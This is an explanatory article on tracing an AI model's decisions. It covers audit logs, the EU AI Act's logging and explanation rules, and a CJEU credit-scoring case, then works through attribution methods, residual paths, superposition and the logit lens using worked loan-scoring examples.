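# Tracing an AI model's decision back through its internal steps

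## What it takes to trace a decision, and how a simple model allows it

An AI model turns an input, such as a loan application or a question typed into a chatbot, into an output, such as a score or a written answer. Tracing a decision means working back from the output to find which parts of the input affected it, how much, and through what steps. An audit trail is a record that lets someone follow how a decision was made. The term comes from accounting, where an auditor can follow a figure in the yearly accounts back to the invoices behind it. Researchers who try to give AI models something similar call their field interpretability.

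People mostly want to trace a decision when it has gone against someone. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of a refused loan. The applicant may want to know the reasoning to make a stronger application next time, or to contest the refusal if it rested on a false premise. The firm that runs the model needs to find the fault before it can correct it. If the decision did serious harm, a court may have to settle whether the lender, the software supplier or the model's developer is responsible. According to *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), the Austrian Social Ministry's manual for businesses, people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

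A mobile phone operator in Vienna refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed her credit standing as very good. In 2019 an Austrian court held that these explanations did not let her understand how the agency had reached its assessment. Six years later the parties were still disputing what the agency had to tell her.

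### A log and an explanation

A log of events records which version of a model ran, when it ran, what input it received and what output it returned. An explanation shows why the output followed from the input. Both are called audit trails, and it is easy to have the log without the explanation. A log of CK's refusal could have recorded her data, the time and the result without error, and she still would not have known why she was refused.

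Logs are still useful because a complete log, including the settings for any random choices the model makes, lets an investigator run the same model on the same input and get the same output. The investigator can then confirm what happened and begin to investigate the cause.

*Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) describes an AI-assisted decision as a chain of models, data sources, business rules and human interventions, often controlled by different organisations. Companies that build an outside AI service into their systems often log what goes in and what comes out, but often leave out the model version, the prompt, the documents the system looked up and the thresholds that turned a number into a refusal. If the supplier has since replaced the model, nobody can say which configuration produced the contested result. One remedy, listed by the UK's data protection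 regulator (the ICO) in its checklist for organisations, is to record each update to the model, what changed in it and how the change affects the outputs.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, includes a duty to keep logs and a right to an explanation. These are in separate provisions that apply from different dates.

The logging duty applies to "high-risk" systems, which are mainly those for sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and those built into products regulated under Annex I, such as medical devices. *Article 12*, reprinted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires that these systems technically allow events to be recorded automatically over their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring after the system goes on sale, and to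 monitoring by the organisation that uses it. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. According to the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, the Act gives no specific guidance on which data other systems should record. Under *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months in most cases.

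None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the start of the logging duty to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Even when the duty applies, it will only produce logs of events. Article 12 does not mention what a model computes between receiving an input and returning an output. A provider could store every application, score and timestamp, and satisfy the wording of the article, without having any information about why an application received its score.

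Article 86 gives a person whom a decision significantly and adversely affects the right to an explanation from the organisation that took it. According to the text reproduced in *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* by the compliance firm Prighter, the organisation must explain what part the AI system played in reaching the decision and what the decision's main elements were. The right covers decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places it in Chapter IX of the Act, outside the postponed sections, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. Its practical value before December 2027 is less clear, because it covers only high-risk systems and the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk.

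CK's case rested on an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions about them. The Vienna court had appointed an expert to determine what that meant in practice. The expert wanted the agency to hand over the data it had used about her, the formula, the value she received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

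The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, the Court ruled, because neither is concise and intelligible enough for the person concerned. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), one suitable explanation could be to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result. If the agency believes that the information contains trade secrets, it has to show them to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

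The word "actually" makes that ruling hard to comply with, because a company can explain the procedure in plain language only if someone knows what the procedure was. The press release suggests something much easier, which is to change one entry in the application, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. Anyone with access to a model can do this, however opaque the model is. The result gives the applicant something to act on, but it doesn't show how the model got from the data to the answer.

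### A loan score with nothing left over

For some models the whole procedure is open to inspection. Suppose a lender scores applicants with one formula:

score = 3 × income − 2 × debt

An applicant has an income of 2 and a debt of 1, in the lender's units. Income contributes 3 × 2 = +6 to the score, and debt contributes −2 × 1 = −2, for a total of 4. These two contributions explain the score completely because the model computes it by adding them.

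The formula also shows how changes in income or debt affect the score. One more unit of income raises it by 3, and one more unit of debt lowers it by 2. These are first-order effects, meaning the change in an output caused directly by a small change in one input while everything else stays fixed. In this formula they are the same for every applicant. If the lender approves loans from a score of 5 upwards, our applicant is 1 short. Cutting the debt from 1 to 0.5 or raising the income from 2 to about 2.33 would close the gap, and CK needed an explanation about as short as this one.

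Real lenders use models not far from this one. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression, and according to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* it names interpretability as a motive for the choice. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum like the one above and then passes it through a fixed S-shaped curve to get a probability, so the contributions still add up exactly before the curve. The ICO lists linear and logistic regression as broadly interpretable and artificial neural networks as broadly "black box". In its view the standards of justification in lending largely dictate transparent models. (Some researchers would go further and use only simple models for every serious decision, which is a dispute of its own.)

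A readable formula still has limits. Each contribution is relative to a starting point. The +6 compares our applicant with someone who has no income; compared with an applicant whose income is 3, the same income contributes −3. A weighted sum with ten thousand terms is also no easier to understand than many networks. And the weights can mislead anyone who reads them as facts about the world. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of a linear model of flu risk in which the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Tracing a decision through such a model shows exactly what the model computed, but not whether the lender was right to multiply income by 3.

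### From one step to many

In a patent case, the UK Supreme Court described a neural network as layers of nodes, or "neurons". Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up, adjusts the total by a constant, and passes it through a mathematical function, usually a nonlinear one. Apart from that final function, the calculation is much like the loan formula.

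Nonlinearity matters more than the number of layers. Suppose the lender splits the formula over two layers. The first layer computes A = income − debt and B = 2 × income − debt, and the second adds A and B. For our applicant, A is 1, B is 3 and the total is 4, as before. The total is always 3 × income − 2 × debt, because a stack of weighted sums is equivalent to a single weighted sum. Now let each first-layer neuron output zero whenever its result is negative, which is one of the most common nonlinearities. For an applicant with more debt than income, A becomes zero, and as long as B stays positive the score is 2 × income − debt. The weight on income is now 3 for some people and 2 for others, and to know which applies, we have to look at what the first layer did.

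Nearly all large language models are transformers, a particular design of neural network. A transformer first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a long list of numbers (a vector) for each. At every token position this vector then runs through the whole network, and each layer reads from it and adds to it. Interpretability researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer that finds the vectors x in the residual stream does the following:

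h = x + attention(x)

new x = h + MLP(h)

Attention moves information between token positions. In the sentence "The bank refused the loan because it was risky", it can carry information from "loan" to "it". At each position the model computes a query, a key and a value, each of them a vector. It compares the query at position i with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the comparisons into weights:

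weight of j for i = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all the positions compared

Here q and k are the query and the key, and d is their length. The weights add up to 1, and position i receives a mix of the values in those proportions. A transformer computes new attention weights from each text, unlike the loan formula, whose weights are always 3 and −2.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a large table of learned weights, applies a nonlinearity to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second table. The next layer does the same with its own weights, and large models have dozens of layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. This run from input to next token is called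 a forward pass.

To write more than one token, the software appends each new token to the text and runs the model again. Many current models use this process to write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that precedes the answer. We discuss later whether that reasoning is a reliable record of how the model reached its answer.

Only the first layer works on the token vectors straight from the lookup. The second works on those vectors plus whatever the first layer added, and the fortieth works on the sum of the original vectors and the contributions of thirty-nine layers. Each later layer receives only the total, so an income figure in a loan application doesn't reach the last layer as a separate value with its own weight.

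### In what sense a model interpolates

People often say that a trained network interpolates, meaning that it has seen many examples and gives a new input an answer somewhere between them. This idea is precise when each example has only one measurement. A lender who knows how borrowers with incomes of 2 and 4 repaid can interpolate for an income of 3, but has to extrapolate for an income of 10. If this description also held for large models, we could easily trace a decision by naming the training examples on either side of the new case and calling the answer a blend of them.

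When each example has many measurements, "between" usually means in the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training examples. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, count an input as interpolation when it falls inside the hull or on its boundary, and as extrapolation otherwise. They argue from theory and experiment that interpolation almost surely never happens when each example has more than 100 dimensions, or numbers, and even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072.

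This happens because nearly all of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies close to its boundary, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) points out. Shrinking a square by a tenth along each side leaves 81% of its area, but doing the same to a cube in 100 dimensions leaves about 0.003% of its volume. So almost every example is close to an edge, and a new example almost always lies beyond all the old ones in some direction.

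How much this matters depends on where one measures. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that in image classification all the test images fall outside the hull of the training images, and that classifying them takes significant extrapolation even after a reduction to 64 features per image. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) found that most test samples fall inside the hull in the last hidden layer of typical networks, which holds the numbers computed just before the output. He also found that measures of closeness to the training data tracked accuracy better than being inside the hull did. His result on the hull differs from the one in *Over-parameterization*, though the two need not concern the same set of features. If he is right about the last layer, the layers that the easy audit trail skips are the ones that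 turn an input from outside the range of the raw training data, layer by layer, into something that resembles that data.

Cao and Yousefzadeh (2022) argue in *Clueless AI* that the AI Act should require every automated decision to come with a notice of whether the model extrapolated. Their example is a young, highly educated immigrant whose car loan application is assessed by a model whose training data included no profile like hers. A sensible bank would have a loan officer look at her case. To the objection that models always extrapolate, which would make the notice uninformative, they reply that many datasets have fewer than 100 features. This is a good reply for a lender's table of twenty columns, but it works much less well for a language model with thousands of numbers per token, where a warning that is always on would help nobody. For such models, "interpolation" is best taken loosely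 to mean that the answers follow patterns in the training data.

### Three scales of repetition

The loan formula transforms its data once, while a language model does so repeatedly, on three scales. Within a forward pass, each layer works on what the earlier layers left in the residual stream. Within an answer, each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next forward pass, so a chain of thought of a thousand tokens takes a thousand passes, and an early mistake can carry through to the end. The largest scale is training, because developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote. A quirk in a new model's answers may have started in an older model's output, which came from its own series of forward passes. Whoever runs the new model will seldom have any record of that earlier computation.

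## How repeated transformation breaks the link from input to output

In the loan formula, removing an input changes the score by exactly that input's contribution. A single nonlinear step is enough to break this rule, and a large language model applies hundreds of thousands of them for every token it writes. Stacking these steps in layers also makes a decision harder to trace, because there are more routes from input to output, one neuron can represent several concepts, and the same concept can take a different form at each layer.

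### Two networks with the same answer

Suppose a lender considers only two facts about an applicant. x1 is 1 if she has a steady job and 0 if she doesn't, x2 is 1 if she has a guarantor and 0 if she doesn't, and s = x1 + x2. The nonlinearity is again the one that replaces negative numbers with zero, usually called ReLU (rectified linear unit). Two tiny networks use it in different ways:

AND gate: output = ReLU(s − 1)

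OR gate: output = s − ReLU(s − 1)

The AND gate outputs 1 only when both facts are true, and the OR gate outputs 1 when at least one is. For an applicant with both a job and a guarantor, s is 2, so both networks output 1 and she gets the loan.

To measure the job's contribution, we can remove it and run the networks again. In the AND gate, s drops to 1 and the output drops from 1 to 0, so the job's effect is 1. Removing only the guarantor has the same effect, so the two effects sum to 2, twice the actual output. In the OR gate, the output stays at 1 if we remove either one alone, so the effects sum to 0, as if nothing had caused the approval.

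Both tests are correct but incomplete. For inputs of 0 and 1, the AND gate computes x1 × x2 and the OR gate computes x1 + x2 − x1 × x2. The product depends on both inputs together, and nothing in the network ties it to one rather than the other. With twenty inputs there can be more than a million such joint terms, one for each group of inputs, and removing the inputs one at a time can't recover them.

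### Sharing out the credit

Attribution methods nevertheless assign each input a single number. The method that needs the least compute is gradient times input, which multiplies each input's value by its first-order effect on the output. The gradient is the list of these effects. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the result as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input became zero. In the AND gate at x1 = x2 = 1, a small rise in either input raises the output by the same amount, so each input gets 1 × 1 = 1. In the OR gate, the rise in s and the rise in ReLU(s − 1) cancel, so each input gets 0. The totals are 2 for the AND gate and 0 for the OR gate, the same misleading totals as before.

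Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used a network equivalent to this OR gate to show that removal and gradients fail in the same way once an output has reached its ceiling. They also described a problem at thresholds. Take one neuron that computes ReLU(x − 10). For x = 9.99, gradient times input gives x a contribution of 0, and for x = 10.01 it gives 10.01, although the output has only moved from 0 to 0.01. (A contribution of −10 from the constant makes up the difference.)

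Integrated gradients avoids both problems by looking at more than one point. It starts from a baseline, an input that stands for "nothing there", and moves in a straight line to the real input, averaging the gradient on the way:

share of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here f is the network, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. With a baseline of zero, both inputs equal α along the line and s equals 2α. The AND gate's gradient is 0 for the first half of the line and 1 for the second, so it averages 0.5. The OR gate's gradient is 1 and then 0, which also averages 0.5.

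Shapley values come from game theory, where the problem is to divide a payout fairly among players who earned it together. The method adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the output on arrival, and averages over all possible orders. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, write this as

φᵢ = (1/d) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] ÷ C(d − 1, |S|)

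where d is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every group S that leaves out input i, v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of groups of that size. With two inputs, the formula averages the effect of arriving first and the effect of arriving second. In the AND gate the job adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second. In the OR gate it adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second. The average is 0.5 in both.

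| At x1 = x2 = 1 | AND gate | OR gate |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of removing each input alone | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Gradient times input | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline zero | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley values, baseline zero | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The last two methods give totals that match the output, but they give the same scores for opposite mechanisms. In the AND gate, each input contributes 0 alone plus half of the joint term of +1. In the OR gate, each contributes 1 alone plus half of the joint term of −1. Both come to 0.5, which is also what each input would score in a network that averages x1 and x2. If the applicant loses her job, her application fails under the AND gate but still passes under the OR gate. She can't tell which will happen from a report that her job and her guarantor counted equally.

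Supporters of Shapley values have a good reason for accepting this. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), with suitable choices of v and of the baseline, Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy local accuracy (the shares add up to the prediction), missingness (an absent input gets nothing) and consistency. Calculating them exactly takes a lot of computing time when there are many inputs, because the calculation covers every group of inputs and the number of groups doubles with each new input. SHAP, the best-known family of methods built on Shapley values, therefore includes approximations such as KernelSHAP.

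Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also disagree. Shrikumar and colleagues used a network that outputs the smaller of its two inputs as a test case. For inputs of 2 and 1 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns 0 to the larger input and 1 to the smaller, because only the smaller one limits the output along the line from the baseline to the inputs. Shapley values assign 0.5 to each. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, report an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order of importance.

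They trace much of this disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as what it means for an input to be absent. To leave out an applicant's income, a lender could substitute the incomes of random other applicants, or only those of applicants who match her on everything else. The two methods agree only when the inputs are statistically independent, and income and debt seldom are. The random method may require the model to score a person with a tiny income and an enormous mortgage, a combination that did not appear in its training data.

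### What no such score can settle

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that the problem with the AND and OR gates is general. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the model's prediction and the baseline prediction. If two models are added together, a linear method's scores for the combined model are the sum of its scores for each one. For any moderately rich class of models, a condition neural networks easily meet, such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves.

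An example with one input shows why. In model A, the score equals the applicant's income. In model B, the score rises by 4 for the first unit of income and then falls by 2 for each further unit. Both models give a score of 0 at an income of 0 and a score of 2 at an income of 2, so a complete method must report that income contributed +2 in both. But one more unit of income would raise the score to 3 in model A and lower it to 0 in model B. An applicant who reads "+2" and asks for more hours at work may therefore lower her score. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, because one can add a similar bend to an existing model and calculate its attributions separately.

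The theorem shows that failure is possible but doesn't establish how often it happens. In the experiments in the 2022 preprint *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, complete and linear methods performed close to random guessing, and the plain gradient did better. That makes sense for small changes, because the gradient is by definition the response to a small change. The theorem limits the conclusions people can draw from SHAP's scores. Sarpong and Commey inaccurately summarise it as showing that no attribution method can have a few reasonable properties at once, but SHAP has those properties.

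Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that people decide what they want to know and then query the model repeatedly to find out. For the two gates, running all four combinations of inputs shows the output for every possible input. Such queries don't show how the model produced its answer, and neither does the Court of Justice's suggestion of telling people how different data would have changed the result.

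One defence of attribution, *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, accepts many of the criticisms as guidance for research but objects to "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on an explanation method until its target has a perfect definition. This reply is fair for an engineer hunting for bugs, who can check each lead, but much weaker for the refused applicant, because the two gates call for opposite advice and she has no way to check which advice is right.

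Other researchers have responded by asking narrower questions that can be answered reliably. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that an input with a SHAP score of zero on every real case is not necessarily safe to discard. For data arranged in a ring, they constructed a function whose output clearly depends on an input that scores zero everywhere on the ring. The score is zero because the calculation also uses combinations of values off the ring, where the function's values cancel the input's effect. Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the scores. A small average score then guarantees that the input hardly matters, even with the popular KernelSHAP approximation. *VARSHAP* (2025) proposes a more local variant of Shapley values, whose scores depend less on the model's behavior on remote cases.

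*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) criticizes individual scores more strongly, proving that they fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. It scores groups of inputs instead. For the AND gate, the job and the guarantor would get a joint score of 1, which describes the gate better than a score of one half each. Someone still has to find the right groups, and twenty inputs can form over a million.

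Correlated inputs also make rankings of inputs differ between models. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), when two inputs carry nearly the same information, equally good models will rank them in opposite orders, so no ranking based on one model can be faithful, stable and complete. The paper doesn't fault SHAP, which it says correctly computes each model's Shapley values, but it recommends averaging over many models. Averaging suits a scientist who wants to know which factors predict default, but it doesn't much help a refused applicant who wants to know about the one model the lender used to refuse her.

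### The number of routes doubles with every block

Even if each step were perfectly additive, there would be too many routes to follow. Each attention or MLP step in a transformer is a residual block: it adds its result to the residual stream, while the old contents travel past it along a skip connection. Information can therefore go through a block or around it. Write y0 for the input and f1, f2 and f3 for three blocks. If the blocks were linear, the output would be

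y3 = y0 + f1(y0) + f2(y0) + f3(y0) + f2(f1(y0)) + f3(f1(y0)) + f3(f2(y0)) + f3(f2(f1(y0)))

That is eight terms, one for each way of entering or skipping the three blocks. With n blocks there are 2ⁿ terms. A transformer with 80 layers has 160 blocks, two per layer, and 2¹⁶⁰ is about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. The actual number of paths is higher because attention also lets information move between token positions.

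Real blocks are nonlinear, so the eight terms don't even exist as separate quantities. The second block receives y0 + f1(y0) as one vector, and its response to the sum differs from the sum of its responses, just as the AND gate's does. The expansion becomes exact again for first-order effects, because the effect of a small change does split into one term per route. (Matrix multiplication can add up all the routes without listing them, which the attribution graphs described later rely on.)

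An early study of image networks, *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016), gave some hope that most routes don't matter. It measured how much of the gradient reached the input along routes of different lengths in a trained network with 54 residual blocks. More than 95% of routes pass through 19 to 35 blocks. But the gradient shrank exponentially with the number of blocks it passed through, and almost all of it came from routes of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all routes.

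A simplified calculation shows how so few routes can dominate. Suppose every block passes on a quarter of any small change, while a full copy of the change goes around the block. A route through k blocks then carries (1/4)ᵏ of the change. Long routes are more numerous, but each carries much less, so the average length is about 11 blocks when routes are weighted by what they carry, compared with 27 when all routes count equally.

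Veit and colleagues tested whether the long routes were necessary by training a second network in which each batch of examples used only 23 of the 54 blocks. Its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also deleted single blocks from the trained network. Most deletions made no noticeable difference, whereas deleting any layer from an older design without skip connections reduced its performance to chance.

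These findings are ten years old and concern gradients during training in image classifiers, so they don't establish which routes carry a language model's answers. They wouldn't make it practical to list routes in any case, because 0.45% of 2⁵⁴ is still about 80 trillion. The deletions show a different difficulty for anyone tracing a decision. If the network works almost as well without any one block, removing blocks one at a time gives nearly every block a score near zero, as it did for both inputs of the OR gate. (Language models also have backup components, which a later section covers.)

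### Several concepts in one neuron

Unlike the inputs discussed so far, such as income or guarantor, the numbers inside a model have no names, and a number often has no single meaning. A model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, which researchers call superposition.

Suppose a model stores three concepts in two neurons whose values can be positive or negative. It represents mortgages as (1, 0), chess as (−0.5, 0.87) and cooking as (−0.5, −0.87), three arrows that point as far apart as possible on a page. To read out a concept, a later layer multiplies the two neuron values by that concept's pair of numbers and adds the results. A text about mortgages gives 1 for mortgages and −0.5 for each of the others. A ReLU then turns the negative values into zero, so the readout is exact even though the model uses two neurons instead of three.

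Two concepts interfere with each other when they occur together. For a text about a chess player's mortgage, the neurons hold the sum of the two arrows, (0.5, 0.87). Mortgages and chess each read as 0.5, half their proper strength, so the scheme works well only if the concepts rarely coincide. It also works better in larger models, because random directions overlap less when there are more numbers. Two random directions among 4,096 numbers typically overlap by only about 1/√4096, or 0.016, where 1 would mean the same direction. A large model therefore has room for far more concepts than numbers, as long as few concepts are active at once.

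The first neuron's value of 0.5 could come from mortgages at half strength, or from mortgages and chess both at full strength. Someone tracing the decision could correctly find that neuron 1 raised the score by 0.2 and still not know which concept was responsible. Removing neuron 1 as a test would disturb all three concepts. The nonlinearities make this worse because they act on neurons rather than concepts, so chess can affect how a neuron responds to mortgages. Researchers therefore try to trace features, the directions that represent recognisable concepts, but must first find them.

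### The same concept in a new direction

A direction that represents mortgages at one layer may not represent them at the next. For example, if a layer rotates two-number vectors by 90 degrees, a mortgage represented by (1, 0) becomes (0, 1). The rotation loses no information, and the concept can be recovered at full strength from the second number in any later layer that uses it. But an investigator who kept watching only the first number would wrongly conclude that the model had dropped the concept.

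Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, measured how much the layers of three mid-sized language models (Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B) rotate their input. For each layer they computed the Jacobian, a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. They then compared the input directions to which the layer responds most strongly with the output directions of those responses. A score of 1 means the directions are the same, and pure rotation would score 0.016. Llama scored about 0.04 at layer 2, near the start, and 0.70 at layer 29, near the end. So the early layers mostly rotate their input, while late layers change its direction less, largely because the skip connection dominates there.

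They also checked whether one layer's strongest outgoing directions match the directions the next layer is most sensitive to. The match was at or near chance in all three models. This is indirect evidence about concepts, because a direction a layer is sensitive to may not represent anything a person would recognise. Most of the mismatch was also present in OLMo before any training, so training can't be its main source. Still, an investigator can't assume that a direction identified at layer 10 means the same thing at layer 20.

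*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (James Golden, 2025) shows something similar for words. Golden translated the main directions at each layer into the nearest words in the model's vocabulary. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the early layers gave unintelligible fragments. Readable words such as "bridge" and "highway" appeared only later, a change Golden likens to a phase transition. In Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, the main directions of the first ten layers looked very different from those of the last, and began to approach them only at the eleventh. The early layers may well contain information about bridges in a form that the final layer's vocabulary can't translate.

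### Almost exactly linear, one input at a time

Golden's main result is that, for any one input, a language model is equivalent to a linear formula. This seems to contradict much of this section, because every token would then have an exact share in the output, as in the loan formula.

The method relies on the fact that each nonlinear operation in many current models has the form A(x) · x, a multiplier that depends on the input, times the input itself. One common activation function is Swish, which computes x × sigmoid(x), where the sigmoid is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. For x = 2 the sigmoid is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. If we hold the 0.88 fixed and treat it as a constant, the function becomes 0.88 × x, which is linear. Golden does the same for attention, by holding the attention weights fixed, and for the rescaling steps between layers. With all the multipliers frozen, the entire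 model collapses into one table of weights per input token:

output = J₁ · x₁ + J₂ · x₂ + … + Jₖ · xₖ

Here xᵢ is the vector for token i and Jᵢ is its table. In the later version of the work, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, this sum reproduces, with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, the vector from which the model predicts its next token. That error is little more than rounding error. Golden demonstrated this on several model families, with up to 14 billion parameters in that version. A few directions account for most of the tables' effect, and many of these directions translate into words related to the prompt or the prediction.

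The sum is exact, but only for one input. If x changes from 2 to −2, the sigmoid drops to 0.12 and Swish outputs −0.24, while the frozen formula predicts −1.76. Golden writes that a short distance away the linear map will be "extremely different". Real prompts consist of whole tokens and never land on the points in between, so he suggests this may not matter much. But someone who contests a decision usually wants to know what would have happened with a different input, and each different input needs a new table.

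The frozen weights also do not measure first-order effects, or how the output responds to small changes in the input. At x = 2, the frozen weight for Swish is 0.88, but the true slope is about 1.09 because a small rise in x also raises the sigmoid. The ordinary Jacobian contains the true slopes, but it failed to reproduce the model's output in Golden's tests. In these models, an input's exact share of the output differs from the output's exact sensitivity to that input.

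An exact match at one input is also weaker evidence for a set of weights than it sounds, because other weights can give the same score. The loan applicant with an income of 2 and a debt of 1 scores 4, and the lender's formula gives 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4. But 2 × 2 + 0 × 1 is also 4, and so is 0 × 2 + 4 × 1, which would credit the whole score to her debt. Golden's weights are much less arbitrary, because they follow from the model's own operations, but their tiny error confirms only that the arithmetic is right.

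The deeper problem is that freezing ignores how inputs set the switches. Consider a network that outputs x1 if x2 is positive and 0 otherwise, with x1 = 4 and x2 = 1. The output is 4. With the switch frozen in its "on" position, x1 has a share of 4 and x2 has a share of 0, which add up to the output exactly. Yet x2 is the reason the output isn't 0. The same happens in the OR gate, where freezing the ReLU leaves s − (s − 1), so the constant 1 gets all the credit and the job and the guarantor get none. Golden's method applies to models without such constants, but those models still have many switches in their attention weights and activation functions.

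In "The bank refused the loan because it was risky", a frozen attention weight of 0.8 would show that most of what reached "it" came from "loan", but not why the weight was 0.8 rather than 0.1. The model computed the weight by comparing a query with a key, and other words in the sentence may have shaped both. When the weights are frozen, a word that affects the answer only by redirecting attention gets no share of the credit.

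Other studies provide evidence that large models are simpler than their size suggests. Fernando and Guitchounts followed small changes from the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B to the last and found that only about seven of 4,096 possible directions survived. In OLMo, the equivalent number was about 326 before training and 42 after, so training produces much of the simplification. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) reports that, on tasks such as detecting irony or hate speech, a linear model with only 32 dimensions predicts almost perfectly how GPT-2-large, a 2019 model, responds to small additions at each layer. The predictions were more accurate for larger language models.

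That result goes beyond Golden's in one way, because it predicts how the output responds to changes as well as the output for a fixed input. But it holds only within a given context, and it predicts only how far the output will move. Finding out why a switch was on requires tracing the numbers that set it, which come from earlier layers with their own switches.

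## Reading the intermediate steps inside a model

A language model can answer "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" with just "8". A person would first think of "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. If the model does the same, the unlabeled numbers passed from layer to layer must include a representation of spiders. Researchers look for it by translating the model's hidden states into words. A hidden state is the vector in the residual stream at one token position after one layer.

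### Putting a hidden state into words

The logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, borrows the model's own last step. After the final layer, a model multiplies its vector by a large table, the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, or logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens does the same to a hidden state from an earlier layer:

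logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here h is the hidden state, W is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the model's usual rescaling. The result is a ranked list of tokens, roughly what the model would output next if it stopped at that layer.

This works well in a simple setting. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts and gave it two-hop questions, which chain two facts together. The bridge is the item that links the two facts, such as the spider. By layer 5 the logit lens gave the bridge a high probability, and the probability of the answer rose in later layers.

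But the logit lens assumes that a concept has the same direction in a middle layer as in the last one. In the previous section, a layer rotated the direction for mortgages from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Suppose the unembedding matrix reads chess from the first number and mortgages from the second. Before the rotation, a text about mortgages has the hidden state (1, 0), so the logit lens translates it as "chess". Such errors are worst in the early layers, which rotate their input the most.

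Patchscopes, a method from 2024, uses the model itself to describe a hidden state in text. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it with a prompt that briefly describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ends in a placeholder, x. They copied one hidden state from the model's run on a question, pasted it over the placeholder and let the model continue the prompt. If the hidden state stands for spiders, the continuation might describe a spider. Because the output is ordinary text, it can include names of any length.

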